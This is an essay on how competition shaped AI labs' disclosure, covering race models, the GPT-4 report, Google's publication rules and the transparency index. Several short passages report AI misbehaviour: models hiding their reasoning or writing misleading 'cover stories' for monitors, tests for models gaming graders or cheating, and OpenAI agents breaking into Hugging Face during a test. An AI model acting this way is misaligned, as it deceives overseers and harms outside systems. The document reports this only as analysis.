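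A firm can't easily publish only the work that is useless to rivals, because the research that helps it most also tends to help other firms. In the manuscript, papers cited by a company's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

These results are hard to apply to AI labs for two reasons. The study counts papers, so a fall could mean that a firm did less research, which is how Arora and colleagues mostly interpret it, or that it did the same research and published less of it. AI labs have increased their research enormously, so only the second explanation could apply to them. The effect is also modest. A 10% fall in the number of papers is much less drastic than refusing to describe a flagship product, though a count of papers would not detect such a refusal.

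American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). At the time, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American physicists began to conceal their results around 1940, as a bomb came to look more feasible. This fits the idea that researchers stop publishing when a valuable result seems within reach. But fission had also become frightening, and there was a war on, so this case, like GPT-4, can't show whether the secrecy came from rivalry or fear of misuse.

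### Does secrecy make the race more dangerous?

If competition makes labs more secretive, the secrecy may change how they compete. Labs that don't know how far ahead their rivals are might take either more or fewer risks.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster. The teams also have some degree of enmity, meaning how much they would mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

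Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. For two teams with maximum enmity, and with capability varying over a range twice as wide as safety does, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero when teams know no capabilities, 33% when they know only their own, and 42% when they know everyone's.

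When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which means all the teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind, even if both are strong.

Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If the teams have half the maximum enmity, and capability varies over a range half as wide as safety does, the same formulas give a risk of 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Total ignorance is still safest, at 50%, but a lab can't easily avoid finding out how good its own model is.

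The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a model of two states, where a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They call a race more decisive when a small lead improves the leader's chances more. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above 6 on their scale, and safer when it was below 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning.

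When rivals learn that they are far apart, the laggard may give up and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing, but if they learn that they are close, both may abandon precautions. That second effect is larger in highly decisive races, because a slight advantage is worth so much.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can do harm. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Had the Americans known this earlier, they might have been less hurried. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to show that revealing information can also be dangerous. The launch showed that the race was close, and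 Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that he had been content to let wait.

Secrecy and openness can probably both push AI labs to rush. A lab may hurry a release because it hears rumours of a rival's secret breakthrough, or because it sees a rival one point behind on a public test. Much depends on how decisive the race is, and nobody has a good way to measure that. If customers can switch between similar models and several firms can survive, the race is probably not very decisive, and publishing capabilities should usually help. If the first lab to automate its own research would leave the rest behind, the race might be extremely decisive.

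These results are about knowing a rival's capabilities, not its methods. Publishing either counts as openness, but in the race models a published test score changes what the teams know about the gap between them, while a published training method changes the gap itself by helping a competitor catch up.

The difference between publishing capabilities and publishing methods can reverse the conclusion. In the version with public capabilities and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a limit of 1. A leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If it publishes a method that reduces its lead to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. This is a simple form of Bostrom's argument that openness makes races closer. So someone could favour publishing capabilities and oppose publishing methods without contradiction.

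But whether a larger lead is safer depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology, supports keeping the gap wide when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. In those cases, the laggard won't use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile, because a desperate laggard may gamble.

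Sharing methods might also make the rivals less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust, and warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Publishing a method may narrow a lab's lead, but it may also reduce the enmity that makes a narrow lead dangerous. We can't tell from the models which effect would be larger in practice.

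They also don't explain why labs disclose what they do, since they take the level of information as given and work out its effects on safety. A lab that decides what to disclose for commercial reasons will tend to advertise its capabilities and hide its methods. Its rivals then know how close the race is but get little help catching up. This is safer than full openness if wide leads make labs careful. If the race is decisive, it is more dangerous than labs not knowing where the others stand.

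## What did the leading labs stop publishing after GPT-4?

OpenAI published GPT-3's training details in 2020 but withheld nearly all of the same details for GPT-4 in 2023. It released neither model's weights, so a change in its policy on weights doesn't explain the difference.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It listed five sources of text and each one's share of the training mix, including 60% from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 3% from Wikipedia. It also acknowledged that a bug in the filter had left some test material in the training data, and that training the model again would have cost too much.

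Outsiders could use these numbers to estimate how much computation the training took. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 therefore needed about 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. That is around 14,000 times as many as Google reported for its larger 2017 Transformer.

The GPT-3 paper also left out some details of its training data. About 16% of the training mix came from two collections, Books1 and Books2, which Brown and colleagues described only as "internet-based books corpora." As with BERT, an outsider could have built a similar model but could not have repeated the training run exactly.

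OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the number of parameters and training tokens, so nobody can use it to do the same calculation for GPT-4.

| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion, plus the sizes of seven smaller models | Withheld |
| Architecture | Number and width of layers, attention pattern, 2,048-token context | A "Transformer-style" model, with no further details |
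| Data | Five sources, with token counts and shares of the mix | Public and licensed data, with no list of sources or amounts |
| Computing power | Type of chip, and a chart of the total computation | Withheld, and charted only relative to GPT-4 itself |
| Training method | Batch size, learning rate and number of tokens | Next-token prediction, then training on human feedback, with no settings |
| Evaluations | More than two dozen language datasets | Professional and school exams, standard benchmarks, tests in 26 languages |
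| Safety tests | Sections on misuse, bias and energy use | A long system card, with adversarial testing by outside experts |

The labs published more of the information in the bottom two rows of the table and stopped publishing the rest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in roughly the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. It also published the results for each exam, including those on which GPT-4 did badly.

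OpenAI also published how it had predicted GPT-4's performance. It fitted the equation L = aCᵇ + c to much smaller models, where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that no amount of computing would remove. The equation predicted GPT-4's final error accurately, even though none of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Rivals could learn from this that such predictions work at very large scale, which is useful to know before paying for a large training run. But OpenAI did not give the fitted values of a, b and c, and it drew its chart on a scale where GPT-4's computing power equals 1, so rivals could not learn how large the run was.

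OpenAI did discuss one kind of training data, material from the benchmarks used to test models. It said that GPT-4's training had included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a collection of school maths problems. It also said that some of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had got in by accident, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. These disclosures help readers decide whether to believe the scores, so a lab that wants its scores to impress people has a reason to be open about this much, even if it hides everything else about the data.

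OpenAI's researchers were slightly more forthcoming in interviews. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, then a member of the technical staff, attributed part of GPT-4's better accuracy to its larger size and more training data. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), said the company had spent about six months fine-tuning the model after its main training. He said it had also used feedback from ChatGPT's users and had GPT-4 generate simulated conversations for its own further training. Competitors therefore learned roughly what OpenAI had done, but not the quantities involved.

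### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI's GPT-4 report omits details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". OpenAI explained this in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models such as GPT-4.

This differs from the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing and did not mention rivals as a reason. The 2023 sentence listed competition first. Sutskever told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview for The Verge, that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become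 the more important reason as models became capable of greater harm.

Sutskever gave Kahn much the same answer for Fortune. He said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly.

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied, and he predicted that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. His answer is odd because he had told colleagues in 2016 that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open later. He may have meant that the early openness was a mistake even at the time, or he may just have been giving a journalist a short answer.

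Vincent asked Sutskever whether OpenAI was keeping its training data secret for fear of copyright suits. Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist was treating the choice of text as part of the product, whereas researchers at Google had treated it in 2017 and 2018 as something to list in a methods section. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked if OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

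Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the software company Nomic AI, objected that people need to know what data a model was trained on to guess where it will fail. He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that hadn't been trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that letting more people study the models had some merit, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. In the report, OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. This would not be publication, because OpenAI would choose the advisers and share the details privately with only a few of them.

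### The models of 2026

The same division between long evaluations and short accounts of training remained in 2026. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long. The introduction covers the training data, the crowd workers and the decision to release in about four pages, while the tests for catastrophic risks take up more than thirty.

Anthropic spent less than a page of its card for the later Claude Opus 5 on the training data and process together. It was hardly more specific about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, whose data it described as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. A competitor could learn about as much from that description as from OpenAI's single sentence on GPT-4's data. Anthropic did disclose that the two versions have the same weights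 and differ in their safeguards against misuse, which a customer could not easily have found out.

OpenAI gave one hardware detail for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, that it had refused to give for GPT-4. It said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. To work out how much computing the training took, an outsider would also need to know how long it lasted and how much of that time the chips were busy. The number of chips alone doesn't help anyone copy the model, and it is good advertising for a company raising money to build data centres.

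Developers have also begun to publish summaries of their training data, because the European Union's AI Act requires it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data and is dated 2 September, one day before the launch. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does the same for Claude Opus 5. The summaries are, at least on paper, a move back towards openness, but because they are mandatory, they are weak evidence of what labs would choose to share. A lab also loses less to competitors by describing its data if the law makes its rivals describe theirs.

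### Google's new rules on papers

Google is a better test than OpenAI of whether competition reduces publication, because OpenAI had said years earlier that it expected to publish less, and Google had not. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had for years run his department much like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023 he told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

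ChatGPT had come out three months before, and Google, fearing for its search business, had responded by declaring a "code red" (Fortune, 2026). Under Dean's policy, Google would release a paper only after it had had a chance to build the findings into its products. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays the Post's account, the change came partly from a worry inside Google that its published papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

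This worry was reasonable because, by early 2023, OpenAI was reaching hundreds of millions of people with a product based on Google's Transformer, and Google had far more to lose than when it released BERT for free.

According to the same account, Google also sped up its AI product launches, apparently within a few months of slowing its research publications. The rule let product teams use a finding first, but Google could still publish it later and get some of the credit.

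The Post relied on people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change, so outsiders can't check the policy's exact wording or how strictly managers applied it. Two years later the Financial Times reported in more detail on similar rules at Google DeepMind, the division Google formed by merging its main AI research groups. Seven current and former scientists there said the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its edge, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

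According to the newspaper extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now made generative AI papers it considered "strategic" wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

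The six-month embargo suggests that DeepMind expected a paper to lose most of its commercial value in about that time. Managers would presumably keep a method secret for years if they thought it would stay valuable that long, and an embargo would annoy researchers for very little benefit if rivals would find the method within weeks. But six months could also simply be a round number that both managers and scientists could accept.

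Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google had an obvious commercial reason to hide its own models' weaknesses. But if it cared only about beating OpenAI, it would have wanted to publish the work on OpenAI's models. Withholding that work didn't protect any of Google's methods. Perhaps Google feared retaliation or didn't want to look petty.

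According to *Shifting Tides*, joshuaberkowitz.us' summary of the report, DeepMind replied that the rules let researchers know early what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both sides could be right, since DeepMind could publish that many papers and still embargo the few dozen that would help a competitor most.

DeepMind has kept publishing science outside its main commercial race. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules. But in September 2026, Fortune reported that DeepMind had published predictions of the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome. These predictions are valuable to biologists but of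 little use to anyone building a rival to Gemini, Google's language model. If the stricter rules are mainly about competition in language models, they should allow this sort of work.

Google's output could also fall simply because it moves scientists from open-ended research to products, even if its publication rules stay the same. By July 2026 Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work within a year, according to a Financial Times analysis relayed by PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The next month Dean left the company, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped back from his role on the same day, as Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* reported. Competition might still be the reason, but it would act through staffing rather than secrecy, which is closer to what Arora and colleagues found among American manufacturers.

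### Hiding the model's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which earlier models had not done in the same form. OpenAI showed users the answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning, but hid the original text.

In its announcement of o1, OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble when it decided to keep the model's reasoning private. The monitoring argument is that OpenAI may want to read the reasoning to find out whether a model is planning to deceive somebody. If it trains the model to make the reasoning look polite, the model may learn to hide its plans, so OpenAI leaves the reasoning alone. But untrained reasoning could contain things that OpenAI wouldn't want customers to see, so it doesn't show it to them.

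That is a serious argument, but it can't explain the competitive reason OpenAI gave. A rival can collect a model's outputs and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Answers alone are useful for this, but worked solutions are much more useful because they contain the intermediate steps that a weaker model struggles to find. Hiding o1's reasoning let OpenAI sell the model while withholding the output most useful for training other models.

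Competition soon pushed towards openness as well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its reasoning to users. On 31 January Altman said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about being open, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He favoured publishing more research. In the same session Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said the company would show more of its models' reasoning. He said that showing all of it would lead to competitive distillation, but users wanted to see it, so OpenAI would look for a balance.

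I think Weil's answer is one of the clearest statements of the trade-off from anyone at a leading lab. Revealing the reasoning could help a lab compete for customers, but it could also help competitors imitate its models.

By late 2026, even people inside the labs could not always read their models' reasoning. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) relays that sources at both labs told the news outlet Axios their most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, publishing all of a model's written reasoning would reveal less about how the model works than it would have in 2024.

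### What the labs still publish

Closed labs still release a lot of text, but much of it is no longer scientific papers. A team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies how science is done, looked at all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. The team counted papers and preprints on which a company's researcher was first or corresponding author. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported that more than half of the companies had none.

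OpenAI was far from the worst of the companies studied. It received almost 40% of all the citations in the dataset, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 staff had published five or more qualifying papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, which is a large omission because these companies now announce most of their work there. It also included many firms that never did much research, so it can't show how many firms stopped publishing.

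Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, commenting on the study, explained that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, who also commented on the study, called Google's Transformer paper a classic cautionary tale. He said Google had patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

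The labs' safety documents have grown since GPT-4, and few companies in other industries publish this much about the dangers of their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model tries to game its graders. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training and to warn that finding no failures in testing does not show that the model will be reliable elsewhere. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two models had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released, and named the tests.

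The labs say less about how they reduced those dangers. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI credits the model's better behavior to improvements ranging from the mix of training data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If another lab knew exactly what OpenAI had changed, it might well make its own models safer. It might also make them more capable, so these details are trade secrets as well as safety research.

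Labs also sometimes publish safety reports late or with parts missing. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after it released the model in 2025, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager", according to a headline on Fortune's *DeepMind Technologies* page. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 links to a risk report from August 2026, but the public copy is redacted.

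The labs have also kept publishing research into interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found, for example, that when the model writes rhyming verse, it often picks the rhyming word before it starts the line. The paper describes the method in detail, but outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the same model because Anthropic has not released its weights. They can use the method only on models whose weights they can download.

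The newest kind of publication is results produced by a model. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Axios reported that he had used an unreleased research version of Claude, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026).

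In terms of the earlier inequality, publishing proofs greatly benefits a lab's reputation and gives up almost no lead time. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, so the lab gets full scientific credit. A competitor who reads all 722 manuscripts will learn that OpenAI has a very capable model, and perhaps something about its style of reasoning, but very little about how to train one.

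OpenAI and Anthropic now publish results from methods, and sometimes from whole models, that outsiders can't see. This reverses what Vaswani and colleagues did in 2017, when they published a method that other people used to get results. Inc. Russia notes that the characteristics of the unreleased models remain secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the models are as dangerous as some of the labs' employees told Axios they are.

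### Outside evaluators and new disclosures in late 2026

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap, since they test models that the public can't examine. But in October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

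According to the Reuters account in РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, the labs feared that evaluators might pass their technology on to competitors. Measures under consideration included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for several competing labs at once. Anthropic said it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, but that the evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI said it doesn't insist on full editing but usually removes confidential information.

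In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and outside researchers investigated. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said the changes did not affect the main findings, but readers cannot check this themselves. More than 200 scientists have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations.

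The dispute also makes it harder to separate safety findings that a lab should share from commercial methods that it may keep secret. An evaluator who wants to explain why a model cheats on its tests may have to describe how the lab rewarded it during training, which competitors would also want to know. A lab could therefore sincerely support publishing safety research and still withhold the most useful details.

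OpenAI, by contrast, became more open in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published an essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", calling for industry-wide limits, with progress beyond them depending on whether labs understand how their models behave. Freedom Bunker reports that he also released figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, and quotes Altman as saying the company was "providing a lot of transparency" in the hope that labs could agree on limits.

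Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it is closely related to the error that OpenAI charted for GPT-4 in 2023. The scale of that chart concealed the size of the training run. OpenAI has a new reason for disclosure, which is that it hopes to persuade its competitors to accept a limit, and they are unlikely to agree on one without knowing roughly where everybody stands. Competitors can learn from such figures how far OpenAI has got, but not how to catch up.

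## Do the measurements show a decline in openness?

The GPT-4 report and Google's rules on papers are individual cases, and someone arguing that AI had become more open could also find cases. A measurement that treats many companies alike leaves less room to pick examples. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4). The companies averaged 37 points out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025 (the researchers usually give this as 40).

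Much of the sharp rise comes from a change in how the researchers collected the information, and about two-thirds of the sharp fall that followed comes from a change in which companies they scored.

### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its flagship model, with one point for each yes. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, including data, computing power and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, such as its architecture, its abilities and the risks the company tested for. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

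A yes means only that the company disclosed the information. For example, a company earns the point for carbon emissions by publishing the figure, however large it is.

Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they made 1,300 judgements each, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could object or supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage, so the scores depend partly on how much time a company's staff spend on the index.

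None of the 100 questions is about whether a company publishes research papers. Releasing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing the terms of use. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and still scored 32, three points less than OpenAI, which disclosed neither the weights nor the size of its o3 model. DeepSeek scored lower because it disclosed less about risks, safeguards and monitoring after release. Those are reasonable things to ask about, but the total scores rank OpenAI higher even though DeepSeek shares more of its methods.

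| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Data properties, 2025 | Computing power, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | 0% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 0% | 11% |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 20% | 44% |
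| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 20% | 22% |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 20% | 11% |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | 0% | 11% |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns show the share of points each company earned on five questions about the size and make-up of its data and nine about computing power. Some of the earlier totals are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report. AI21's 2024 score is a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports only that the company's score later fell by less than 10 points. Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 produce the average they report.

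### The rise after GPT-4

The first edition came out seven months after GPT-4, so the index can't show how much openness fell between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or between 2018 and 2023. OpenAI had just withheld nearly all of GPT-4's training details, but it still scored 48 in that edition, well above the average, by earning points in other areas.

Scores then rose in a year when the prediction implied they would fall. The largest technology companies had rushed to compete after ChatGPT's release, but all six companies that the researchers have scored in every edition did better in 2024 than in 2023.

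Much of this rise came from a new procedure. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which the companies could use to disclose previously unpublished information. On average, companies disclosed new information for 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Such disclosures accounted for roughly half of the points that AI21 and Writer earned.

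The rise still reflects real disclosures by the companies. Several revealed for the first time how much computation had gone into their flagship models. AI21 reported 6 × 10²³ operations, about twice as many as GPT-3 needed. If a company reveals something as soon as academics ask for it, rivalry probably wasn't the main reason it hadn't disclosed it earlier. More likely, nobody had been responsible for publishing it.

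The 2023 scores may also be a little too low, because the search was done entirely by humans, who presumably missed some information. In 2025, the researchers also ran an AI agent for six companies, and it found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Most of this information concerned what happens after release. The agent found almost nothing they had missed on training data and computing power, so those scores are less likely to be too low.

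### The fall from 58 to 40

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average fell 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the average for the whole index fell 17. The four companies new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the five that dropped out had averaged about 64 in 2024. This change in which companies were scored would have lowered the index's average a lot even if no company had changed what it disclosed.

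The questions changed as well. Only nine of the 100 indicators are unchanged, 36 are adapted from old ones, and 55 are new. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. The researchers now ask for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source, and a company can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier. On balance the 2025 edition is probably harder, so part of even the 5-point drop may be due to the questions. A high score was still possible, since IBM went up by 31 points.

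Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is the largest in the index and one of the hardest to interpret. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report on Mistral 7B, a model with open weights. In 2025 the index's researchers had to write the report themselves, and they scored Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral lost all 15 of its points on data, computing power and methods. The fall reflects both secrecy about the newer model and the lack of a report from Mistral, and the two effects are hard to separate.

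Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that didn't. Part of the gap is probably due to the reports, since only the company is likely to know some of the answers. But the companies that refused to write one also seem to be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights are available, and the companies with their own reports still averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

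The refusals may be a better sign of declining openness than the average score. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, including some with less reason to cooperate, but two of the nine that had written reports in 2024 didn't do so again.

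### The companies in every edition

For the six companies with scores in all three years, the average rose from about 36 in 2023 to about 53 in 2024, then fell to 43. By this measure, they are more open than in 2023, when GPT-4 was released, even though the questions became stricter.

But AI21 and Amazon account for all of the improvement. They started with 25 and 12 points, and AI21 isn't a frontier lab. The prediction is mainly about frontier labs, and the average score for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rose from 44.5 to 52 and then fell to 38. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

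The change in reporting makes the falls at Meta and OpenAI more convincing. Both companies wrote their own reports in 2025, which should have raised their scores, yet both scored lower than when the researchers gathered the information themselves. Anthropic's score is evidence against a decline, since it rose by 10 points between 2023 and 2025 while the company's business grew enormously. The method was similar in both years because the researchers prepared the initial material on Anthropic each time. Google gained one point over the same period.

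Four companies are too few for the average to mean much. Meta's score fell by 23 points, while the other three averaged 41 in both 2023 and 2025. The index shows a large decline at Meta, a moderate one at OpenAI, and none at the other two. It doesn't show that frontier labs in general have become less open since 2023.

### Data and computing power

The prediction is mainly about knowledge that a rival could use, and companies disclosed the least about this. In 2025 they earned on average 27% of the points for disclosing what goes into a model, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for what happens after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the size or composition of their data, and only IBM and Writer said how much computation the final training run took.

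Training data has been among the most secret topics in all three editions, so this is mostly evidence about the level of openness. There is less evidence of a change. Wan and colleagues looked for questions that a company answered in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing how much computation and energy it used and the size of its training data, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and then declined to name one.

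These are real reversals, but some of them withheld little useful information from the public. Anyone who had followed OpenAI knew where it got its computing power. Meta lost a point because it had once disclosed how many chips it used (16,000 Nvidia A100s), but for Llama 4 gave only the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. Chip-hours are more useful than a number of chips for estimating the computation. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If Meta's H100s ran at 40% of that speed, the total was 7.38 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or about 10²⁵ operations, more than 30 times as many as for GPT-3. OpenAI didn't disclose enough about o3 for outsiders to do the same calculation.

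Companies have also become more willing to say why they keep these things secret. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that revealing the number of operations, together with other details, could give competitors an idea of its approach, and that bad actors might use the information too.

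### What other counts show

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, contains a longer series, based on a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with their training code as without it. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 models and made it fully open source for only four.

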